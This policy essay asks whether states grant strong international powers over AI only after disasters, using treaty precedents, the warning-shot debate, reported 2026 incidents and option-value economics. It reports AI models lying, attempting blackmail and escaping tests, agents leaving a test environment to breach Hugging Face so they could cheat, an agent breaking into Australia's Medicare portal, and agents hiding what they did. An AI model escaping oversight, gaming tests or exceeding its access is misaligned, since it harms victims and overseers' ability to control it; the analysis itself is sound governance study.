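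The banking rules work better than their legal status suggests because a bank from a country with lax rules may struggle to borrow or do business elsewhere. If customers and insurers similarly demanded proof of safety from AI developers, an international standard could restrain developers without strong international powers. It would do less to restrain a military project because such a project doesn't depend on customers.

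The WannaCry attack of 2017 cost an estimated $8 billion worldwide, but states responded only by restating voluntary norms against attacking services such as health care. Leaders may have seen no need for a treaty because the attack was easy to remedy. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, and a security researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address.

COVID-19 was by far the deadliest shock in the table. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The agreement is legally binding, but it has no direct means of enforcement and the United States is not taking part. Negotiators also left the rules on sharing pathogen samples, and the vaccines developed from them, to an annex that states had to agree on before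 any of them could sign the agreement.

The severity of a disaster is a poor predictor of whether states will accept strong international powers. Covid-19 killed millions and led to a treaty without inspectors, while the discovery of Iraq's unfinished nuclear weapons programme led to inspections of undeclared sites. The IAEA already had inspectors, and the governments pressing for the change feared other countries' bombs more than they disliked being inspected. During the pandemic, governments were competing for vaccines and disputing the origin of the virus.

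### Treaties made without a disaster

States have sometimes agreed to restrain themselves before anything went wrong. Sceptics reply that states give up only things they did not much want, so it matters what each treaty required them to sacrifice.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent. Each of its twelve original members, which included the United States and the Soviet Union, may send observers to any base at any time. Seven of the twelve claimed Antarctic territory, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The treaty put those claims on hold without cancelling them. Governments therefore gave up some freedom over land they cared about, though hardly anyone had serious military plans there.

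The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 required the great powers to give up less. It forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit or building military bases on the Moon, but it allows spy satellites and missiles that pass through space. Bombs in orbit would have been harder to control and aim than missiles on the ground. The treaty gives members no right to inspect satellites before launch. It does let them visit each other's Moon bases, but none have been built.

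In October 1995, states adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. It stopped weapons that were close to use. A Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the American military cancelled one of its own that autumn. Armies kept the lasers they most wanted, for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, and no inspectors check compliance with the protocol.

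Of these agreements, the one that required the greatest sacrifice was the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. No disaster had occurred, and both had spent heavily on these weapons. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country. The treaty shows that two hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections in peacetime if each gets to inspect the other, but it is not a precedent for an AI agency because it gave no authority to an international body. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

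### The Montreal Protocol

Both sides of this debate cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. Nobody had yet measured any damage, but the United States, Canada and Sweden banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s based on the hypothesis. Manufacturers fought wider limits for years.

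In March 1985 states signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation on protecting the ozone layer but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century.

The case is hard to classify because the framework came before the shock and the binding cuts came after it. That order suggests that the ozone hole was decisive, but the hole was a frightening warning rather than a disaster. When negotiators met in Montreal, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later stressed that governments had acted on a theory, before anyone had evidence of harm to people.

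The politics were also unusually favourable. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, backed international limits in 1986. The Option Space attributes this to the alternatives DuPont had developed, which were still a few years from the market but could be sold at higher prices if CFCs were limited. Secretary of State George Shultz helped persuade the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, and Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN's environment programme, brokered the compromises.

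The protocol created no inspectorate and cannot close a factory, but its members may not trade CFCs with countries that stay outside. Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that meets certain further conditions can decide. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, without another round of ratification. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

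Members soon used this adjustment procedure. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. Members also created a fund to help poorer countries switch to alternatives. The world has now phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. The procedure is probably the best available answer to the objection that early rules lock in mistakes. An AI treaty could use something similar to change a computing threshold.

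Refrigerators work about as well with DuPont's substitute gases, so governments gave up very little by switching to them. But a company that has to stop a frontier AI training run has no safer product with the same abilities to sell instead.

### Five conditions for agreement

The Option Space compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, and finds that a warning is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions already hold:

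- An established institution can bring states together and draft an agreement.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments have compatible interests.
- A workable solution is available.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. Three Mile Island fell short because the harm stayed within one country, and COVID-19 fell short because governments disagreed about its cause and put their own populations first. The Option Space calls the list a rough map and warns that the conditions overlap.

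The list fits a case outside the comparison fairly well. In 1946 everyone knew what had destroyed Hiroshima, the new United Nations gave states somewhere to meet, and the United States had a detailed plan. But the United States and the Soviet Union wanted incompatible things, which was enough to defeat the plan. Iraq's hidden programme is harder to fit because it had not harmed any other country.

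Compatible interests seem to matter more than the other four conditions, but they are the hardest to identify in advance. An observer in 1985 would probably not have predicted that the Reagan administration would champion a strong environmental treaty. Inferring compatible interests from the agreement that followed would be circular, which is also a problem with Birkland's focusing events.

The five conditions are also of little use in predicting whether states will accept strong powers. None of the agreements in the Option Space comparison let an international body inspect anything without permission. Even Chernobyl, which met every condition, led only to a duty to report accidents and an arrangement for emergency help. An AI crisis that met all five might quickly lead to a treaty on incident reporting without making licensing or halts any more likely.

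### How much the cases can prove

Ten of the sixteen cases in the table followed a shock, and two of those ten (20 per cent) led to clearly strong powers. So did one of the six cases without a shock (17 per cent). The similarity between these rates means little, because reclassifying one case can change them substantially. The one success without a shock was the NPT, but The Option Space suggests that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which took the world close to nuclear war, helped prepare the way for it six years later. If near misses count as shocks, three of the eleven cases that followed a shock led to clearly strong powers, and none of the other five did.

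A determined reader could reclassify other cases as responses to a shock too. An American nuclear test in space disabled several satellites in 1962 and might count as the shock behind the Outer Space Treaty. The Second World War could count as the shock behind almost every agreement states made in the next twenty years.

Writers also tend to choose cases because of how they turned out. Chernobyl is famous among people who study treaties partly because treaties followed. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people but led to no international inspectorate for chemical plants, and it rarely appears in these comparisons. The Option Space selected well-documented cases often mentioned in AI debates, while Wilkinson and colleagues selected three crises that differed in impact and response. Both choices are sensible for drawing lessons, but neither can show how often disasters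 lead to agreements.

A proper test would also have to count the calm years. Suppose that, over 80 years, states granted strong powers twice in the periods just after shocks, which total 20 years, and twice in the other 60 years. Half of the grants would have come in calm years, but states would still have granted strong powers three times as often per year just after shocks. Nobody appears to have collected the data for such a test, and with so few grants the result would be very uncertain.

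Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the struggle over atomic control is a single observation, and that one large shock to decision-making could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how leaders formed their beliefs and made their choices instead of relying on the outcome.

### A narrower claim

The claim that states accept strong international powers only after disasters is false as a general rule. The NPT brought inspectors into most of the world's countries without a new disaster. One could defend the rule by counting the Cuban missile crisis or Hiroshima. But if near misses and old shocks count, the scare over Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 might count too, so the rule no longer gives anyone a reason to wait.

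The cases better support the narrower claim that the most powerful states rarely let an international body control something they value highly, even after a disaster. Shocks have helped most where an agency already existed and needed wider access, or where the leading states no longer wanted the weapon in question.

No treaty in the table let an international body halt work that both leading states considered vital. This weakens the case for expecting states to grant such a power before a crisis, but a crisis may not be enough either, since Hiroshima did not produce one. The NPT and the 1987 missile treaty succeeded because rival governments feared the spread of bombs to other countries, or missiles that could strike within minutes, more than they valued their freedom to act. A disaster might make Washington and Beijing fear unsafe AI in the same way, but the two treaties suggest that strong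 enough evidence of the danger could also persuade them.

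## Would a warning come in time, and would governments act on it?

Governments might come to fear unsafe AI without a disaster if some event showed them the danger in time. People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an event that reveals a much larger danger while people can still respond. Some of them hope for one because they see no other way to get governments to act.

A warning shot leads to adequate powers only if four things happen:

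- The warning occurs before an irreversible loss.
- People who can influence policy recognise it as a warning.
- They attribute it to the right cause.
- Governments respond with powers that match the danger.

This sequence can easily fail even when most of its steps seem fairly likely to succeed. For illustration, suppose a warning has an 80 per cent chance of coming in time. If it does, there is a 70 per cent chance that people recognise it, then a 60 per cent chance that they find the right cause, and then a 30 per cent chance that governments create adequate powers. The overall chance of success would be about 10 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10).

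### Reasons for doubt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make one of the fullest cases for doubt in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't rule out a useful warning but advise against relying on one.

Their first reason is that early signs are ambiguous. In laboratory tests, AI models have lied, tried to blackmail their operators and tried to escape. But they did so only some of the time, in situations researchers had contrived, and perhaps only because they were playing a role. Developers have an incentive to prefer the milder interpretation, so experts may never agree on what a single episode means.

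Yudkowsky and Soares also think harm does not grow in proportion to ability. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. AI systems might therefore show no unmistakably alarming behaviour while they are still too weak to be dangerous.

People also become less alarmed as warning signs repeat. Once AI models have tried to escape, an attempt that is slightly more determined or competent than the last is not news. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

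People could draw the wrong lesson from even an undeniable disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop, so any AI disaster that humanity survives will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real danger was bad people with AI, and that the companies needed to build better models quickly to defend against the next pandemic.

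Governments can also respond to a disaster with strong action against the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if people in governments around the world had prepared for it.

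A warning is less useful if nobody can find the fault behind it. When a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, AI developers cannot trace faults this way and instead retrain a model until the unwanted behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it.

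The weakest step in this case is the claim that only much weaker systems give warnings. This is nearly true by definition for a superintelligence that can already defeat everyone, but there may be a long period in which models can do serious damage and still make mistakes that people notice. A model whose only goal is to pass a test, for example, has little reason to wait until it could win a war. The worry about wrong lessons still applies, because a failure by an intermediate system could look like an ordinary security problem.

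### COVID-19 and research on dangerous pathogens

Yudkowsky and Soares use the COVID-19 pandemic to show how a warning can fail. Biosecurity experts had long worried about gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more deadly or contagious in order to study it, and laboratories had leaked pathogens before. After COVID-19, scientists could not agree whether the pandemic had begun with a laboratory accident. That possibility did not end the riskiest experiments, even though few researchers do such work and a ban would have caused little disruption.

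As of August 2025, however, the research continued largely without restriction around the world. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the pandemic may even have made a ban harder by turning the subject into a partisan dispute.

In May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend other funding for it until a new policy was ready. The order applied only to federal money and did not bind other countries.

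An earlier episode is more encouraging. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled samples of anthrax and bird flu. Nobody died, but in October the government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017. The restriction came within months of a few small accidents whose cause was undisputed, whereas a similar one took years after a pandemic whose cause was disputed. This suggests that establishing the cause can matter more than the number of deaths.

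An AI-assisted pandemic might not serve as a warning about AI, because the pathogen's genes would not necessarily show whether a model helped someone design it. The developer might have records of the conversations, but a careful criminal could spread the work over several accounts or use a downloaded model that keeps no records. An AI system that attacked computers would probably leave more evidence.

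### Reasons for hope

An opposing argument is that failures will be frequent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that unreliable AI will fail in minor jobs first, governments will get many warnings and need to act on only one.

With the illustrative numbers above, a timely warning has a 12.6 per cent chance of producing adequate powers (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3). Five independent warnings would give a 49 per cent chance that at least one produced them (1 − 0.874<sup>5</sup>). But if each warning left governments less alarmed by the next, halving its chance of success, the figure for five would be only about 23 per cent. The warnings are also unlikely to be independent, since a government that refuses inspectors after the first incident may have the same reasons for refusing after the fifth.

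Public concern may also build with each visible failure. A voter who dismissed the first three stories about runaway AI might take the fourth seriously because of the earlier ones. Concern can grow without an accident too, for instance through job losses, and polls already show that most Americans are worried.

Self-interest might also lead politicians to act before a crisis. An uncontrollable AI system could kill them and their families, or at least take away their power, whereas delaying a rule on factory safety risks other people's lives. Politicians who understood this might treat AI like the threat of war, which governments prepare for without waiting for an attack.

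There is some precedent for leaders reacting to a danger they have only imagined. In October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. The film was at most one of many influences on that decision, but it changed how he felt without a real attack.

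Personal fear doesn't reliably lead to restraint, though. Some governments grasped the importance of the atomic bomb before anyone had built one, and responded by trying to build it first. A president who believes AI could destroy the country may conclude that the country must control the strongest AI. Leaders are more likely to agree to a treaty if they fear the technology more than they fear each other.

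### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested these expectations. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a version of Mythos it was using internally had gained access it was not supposed to have. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company found out when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park.

The incident that drew the most attention became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced an unusually automated attack on its systems, which it had already reported to the police. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities in an environment it considered isolated, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test and took information that helped them score higher. Booth describes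 the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

In September OpenAI revealed that its agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had also used American government websites in unexpected ways. They had accessed Census Bureau data and public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, seen non-public information or changed any SEC data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

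An incident in Australia seems to have been more serious. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, the public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox, according to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Görgen also writes that agents "broke into" American government systems, which goes further than OpenAI's own account.

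The incidents show that warnings can come while people still have time to respond, at least for this kind of danger. They also show that AI systems can misbehave outside contrived laboratory scenarios, since the Hugging Face breach began in a test but its victim was a real company.

Recognition worked much less well, especially inside the companies. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that, before the breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. An employee told Booth that the breach felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". This is fairly close to the dulled alarm that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. OpenAI did not notice its agents' visits to the government websites either. Researchers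 at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them, according to Görgen.

Outsiders can recognise only the warnings they hear about. California's SB 53 and a similar law in New York require large developers to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Booth explains that OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version legislators passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying weakened it before the governor signed it.

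People who would rather wait for a warning before granting strong powers have a particularly good reason to support compulsory incident reporting now, because their plan depends on hearing about near misses. Reporting would intrude on national sovereignty much less than inspection would.

### Misaligned models or careless companies?

On 21 September, the UN's Scientific Panel published its first thematic brief, about the Hugging Face breach. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory for the first time. The agents had a misaligned goal (one their developer did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed them to.

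The Panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Even improved safeguards might stop working once such agents could understand them and plan around them. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

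Critics think this blames the wrong party. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the system did what its developer had built it to do. Agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules tend to take harmful shortcuts. In this view, calling the result misalignment makes a company's failure look like a technical mystery. Tucker and colleagues would rather make the company legally liable, which doesn't require settling whether AI might cause human extinction. The Panel had also discussed liability, but warned that it would be hard to establish causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm.

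The two explanations are compatible, since either a better-secured test environment or agents that did not try to cheat would probably have prevented the breach. But they call for different remedies. If carelessness was the main cause, national courts and security rules could prevent most such breaches, and there would be little need for an international body that could halt training. If common training methods produce agents that deceive their developers, every company using those methods has the same problem, and a country that solved it domestically would still be exposed to models from other countries.

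Governments will find the first explanation more convenient because they would have to do less in response. They could make tests more secure, see fewer escapes and believe they had dealt with the danger. That response would be reasonable if the Panel's graver concern is mistaken, but if the concern is correct, governments would have learned the wrong lesson from an accident that everyone had noticed.

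### Who responded, and with what powers

The table lists the main responses of autumn 2026 in order. The last column uses the ladder of powers, which applies in full only to international bodies.

| Date | Response | Who took part | Who stayed out | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | UN Scientific Panel's brief | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Governments have no role in the findings | Advise |
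| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and the European Commission | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, among others | Convene, with a request to explore standards and verification |
| 23 September | Briefing of the UN Security Council | The Council and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face | – | Convene |
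| 29 September | "Morally binding" commitment at the White House | President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies | All other governments | Voluntary standards in one country |
| 4 October | US task force | The US government | All other governments | No international power |
| 9 November | Paris declaration | Six governments and ten companies at first | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Standards and voluntary incident sharing |
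| By 4 December | Three proposals in the US Congress | Their sponsors, with one Republican backing one proposal | Most of Congress so far | National powers to inspect and halt, and in one bill to license; none is law |

The leaders' call, which Finland's president published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came closest to requesting a strong international body. The summer's incidents clearly influenced it, since it mentions AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

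"Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or helping governments compare test results. The thresholds resemble the triggers in proposals for dormant powers, but crossing one would lead only to a meeting. The call would not let the institution license a model, stop a training run or punish anyone, and exploring an institution does not commit any state to joining it.

The list of 21 September had 22 names, two of them Finnish. By the next day, support had grown slightly to 21 countries and the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, a wider group than the usual Western allies, but none of them leads frontier AI.

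On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The heads of two leading American developers were asking for more international coordination than their own president would accept. The requests made at the briefing were weaker than the licensing regimes that Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to impose.

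The Security Council can issue orders that bind states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but the briefing led to none, and either the United States or China could have vetoed one.

A week later the White House offered companies a much lighter arrangement. The commitment of 29 September encourages them to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg explained that this meant each company's own board. Görgen notes that no public authority would receive the reports or impose sanctions. Companies signed the commitment at a lunch with about 20 executives and investors, including Amodei, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

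Trump said the companies were already policing themselves well and that the Justice Department and the FBI would deal with any regulatory matters. He also suggested a committee of ten people to oversee the industry, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration had begun to see AI as a security matter, though not as one for an international body.

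### The Paris declaration

President Macron of France hosted the next attempt on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gave the next day's list. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, making nine governments, but the list had nine companies because it no longer included the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

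Britain, France and Japan were all missing from the leaders' call on 22 September, but by 10 November they had signed an international text on frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign.

The companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and, where appropriate, to support independent evaluation. They also promised to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. That covers the stage when the Hugging Face breach began. The signatories want to share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

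These promises are more specific than those in the leaders' call, but less ambitious internationally. In September, leaders wanted to explore creating an institution, whereas the Paris signatories agreed only that it was worth exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", mainly for reporting incidents. Oversight would stay with national authorities. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak.

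One small change went the other way. The version Canada published on 9 November called for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version of the next day added verification to that list but did not specify who would verify what.

### Bills in Congress

The strongest proposals of the autumn came from members of the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

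These proposals differ in how strictly they would regulate AI before anything went wrong. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would establish full licensing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

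A national regulator of this kind could do much of what Belfield assigns to states in a two-level system, because American companies build most frontier models. It would also give a later treaty an existing institution to work with, but it could equally become a substitute for a treaty. A government that can block a dangerous model itself may see even less reason to let foreigners do so, and none of the three proposals would restrain a Chinese developer.

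### Too little harm, too little time or too many barriers

The incidents quickly changed the agenda. Exactly two months after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 20 leaders and ministers called for tighter control of frontier AI, and two days later the Security Council heard from the companies involved. The response was stronger than the "collective shrug" with which Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity met earlier signs. Some of the meetings would have taken place anyway, since the General Assembly gathers every September, but AI would probably have been less prominent.

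Yet by early December, no response in the table had given an international body binding powers. States had not even made cross-border incident reporting compulsory. The main joint step by the United States and China was still the channel for AI incidents they had agreed on in September, which gave no one authority over either country.

One explanation is that the harm was too small. The known damage from the Hugging Face breach was far below the level at which American state laws require a report, and it didn't disrupt most people's lives. When criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down the main fuel pipeline to the eastern United States, and drivers queued for petrol. That attack was technically much less remarkable than agents escaping from a test, but people could see its effects. An AI incident that closed hospitals might produce a stronger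 reaction than one that exposed test answers.

Governments also had only about four and a half months to act between OpenAI's disclosure and 5 December. States needed five months for the two modest conventions after Chernobyl and six years for the Additional Protocol, so the lack of an AI treaty is almost no evidence that governments won't act. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, so diplomatic efforts are not over. But AI time horizons more than doubled while governments were drafting declarations, if they kept growing at the rate METR estimated.

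Some evidence fits the third explanation, that the barriers are too high, better than it fits the other two. In September Trump rejected the idea of an international regime altogether, rather than saying that the incidents were too minor to justify one or that he needed longer to consider it. Members of Congress, meanwhile, were willing to propose licences and halts under American control. The Option Space found five conditions helpful for agreement, and the most obviously missing was compatible interests among the main governments. The comparison between Trump and Congress is limited, because a sponsor risks little by introducing a bill, and the bill may never pass. Still, it suggests that a shock can raise demand for strong powers at home without making the leading states much more willing to share them.

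## How to weigh a premature institution against an irreversible catastrophe

Anyone deciding whether to push now for strong powers over AI has to compare two possible mistakes. Governments could create an agency the world did not need and be unable to get rid of it, or they could go without one and suffer an irreversible catastrophe. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly about forests and pollution.

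### The value of keeping an option open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to preserve a redwood forest or log it. People can still log the forest next year if they preserve it now, but they cannot bring back ancient trees once they cut them down. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because they can still act on what they learn.

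Suppose that logging a forest this year would earn $10 million at once and $60 million later, while logging it next year would earn only the $60 million. The standing forest will be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal chances, and people will know which by next year. Someone who looked only at averages would log now and earn $70 million, because the standing forest is worth only $50 million on average. Someone who waited would keep the forest if it proved valuable and log it if it proved worthless, for an average of $80 million (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60).

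Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out in a model with two periods. If *P* is the later value of preserving the forest, *D* is the later value of developing it, and E means the average over what might happen, then:

option value = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

In the example, this is $80 million − $60 million, or $20 million, more than the $10 million lost by waiting. Option value is never negative, but it is zero if people learn nothing while they wait or can no longer act on what they learn.

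In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied plans for a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

### Irreversible harm on both sides

Supporters of early powers can compare a halt in AI development to leaving a forest standing, since both keep options open. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue in *Technology Speed Limits* that restraint today preserves the option of stopping later if a technology proves too dangerous. In their model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up, which they cannot reverse, and by waiting, which delays its benefits. The regulator best protects against the worst case by capping how fast a developer may scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. This holds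 even if the developer knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others.

But this model assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, so it leaves out regulatory capture. Critics of early powers can also argue that founding an agency is harder to reverse than waiting, because states that don't found one this year can still do so next year, whereas an entrenched agency may be impossible to abolish.

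*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) shows that a government has a reason to wait if it cannot recover the money it spends on a policy, and a reason to act if the damage cannot be reversed. In one version of the model, a government can pay a fixed sum once to end all emissions of a pollutant, while the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. The government should wait until the harm is *γ*/(*γ* − 1) times as high as an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require, where *γ* depends on the discount rate and the uncertainty. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, yearly volatility of 20 per cent and no trend in the harm, *γ* is 2, so the harm would have to be twice as high.

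That result gives critics of early AI powers only limited support. Pollution in the model builds up gradually, and a government that waits too long can still stop emitting, whereas nobody could set up an agency after human extinction.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also argues for acting early because, when failures spread quickly between connected systems, the harm from delay tends to compound, while the burdens of early safeguards often just add together. This seems right for requirements such as extra testing. It is less convincing for a power to halt development, because the harm from misusing that power could also compound. If a captured agency exempted one developer from a halt, that developer's lead could grow every month.

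Sunstein (2008) concludes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility." Creating an agency and waiting could both lead to irreversible losses, so the right decision depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side. States can make an agency easier to undo by including a sunset clause, and there is no equivalent for extinction. But a government that had used the agency to take permanent control would probably ignore the clause.

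### Why precaution gives no answer by itself

Many laws and treaties refer to a precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires governments to regulate any activity that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too, and the principle therefore forbids every choice, including doing nothing. For example, long trials of a new medicine protect patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal.

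An AI agency raises the same problem. The precautionary principle would require states to create it, because unregulated AI might kill everyone, and would also forbid them to, because the agency might help someone establish a permanent dictatorship. The principle seems to give guidance only to people who ignore one of these dangers. Sunstein attributes this partly to people judging a risk by how easily it comes to mind. Someone who has spent years studying runaway AI will tend to think precaution requires a halt, while someone who has spent years studying dictatorships may think it forbids one.

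Sunstein accepts the weaker claim that governments should not wait for certainty, and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, stronger evidence might justify disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. For AI, this would mean granting stronger powers as the evidence of danger grew, which works only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe.

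Sunstein's later article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) goes further, arguing that when regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should pay for the option to prevent it later. They should also take special precautions against catastrophic worst cases. The law paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses Sunstein's approach to argue that states should regulate AI without conclusive evidence that it threatens humanity. It quotes a diplomat from Vanuatu who said of conclusive proof in the 1991 climate talks, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

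This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty before acting, but it does not settle whether to create a powerful AI agency. Nobody will have conclusive proof of a permanent dictatorship beforehand either, so policymakers have to weigh both dangers together.

### A simple test

The calculation needs six quantities:

- *f* is the chance that an attempt to create early powers succeeds.
- *p* is the chance of an irreversible catastrophe before any usable warning.
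- *r* is the fraction of that risk the powers would remove.
- *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- *C* is the expected cost of the powers, including the chance that someone abuses them.
- *b* is the harm a failed attempt does to later efforts.

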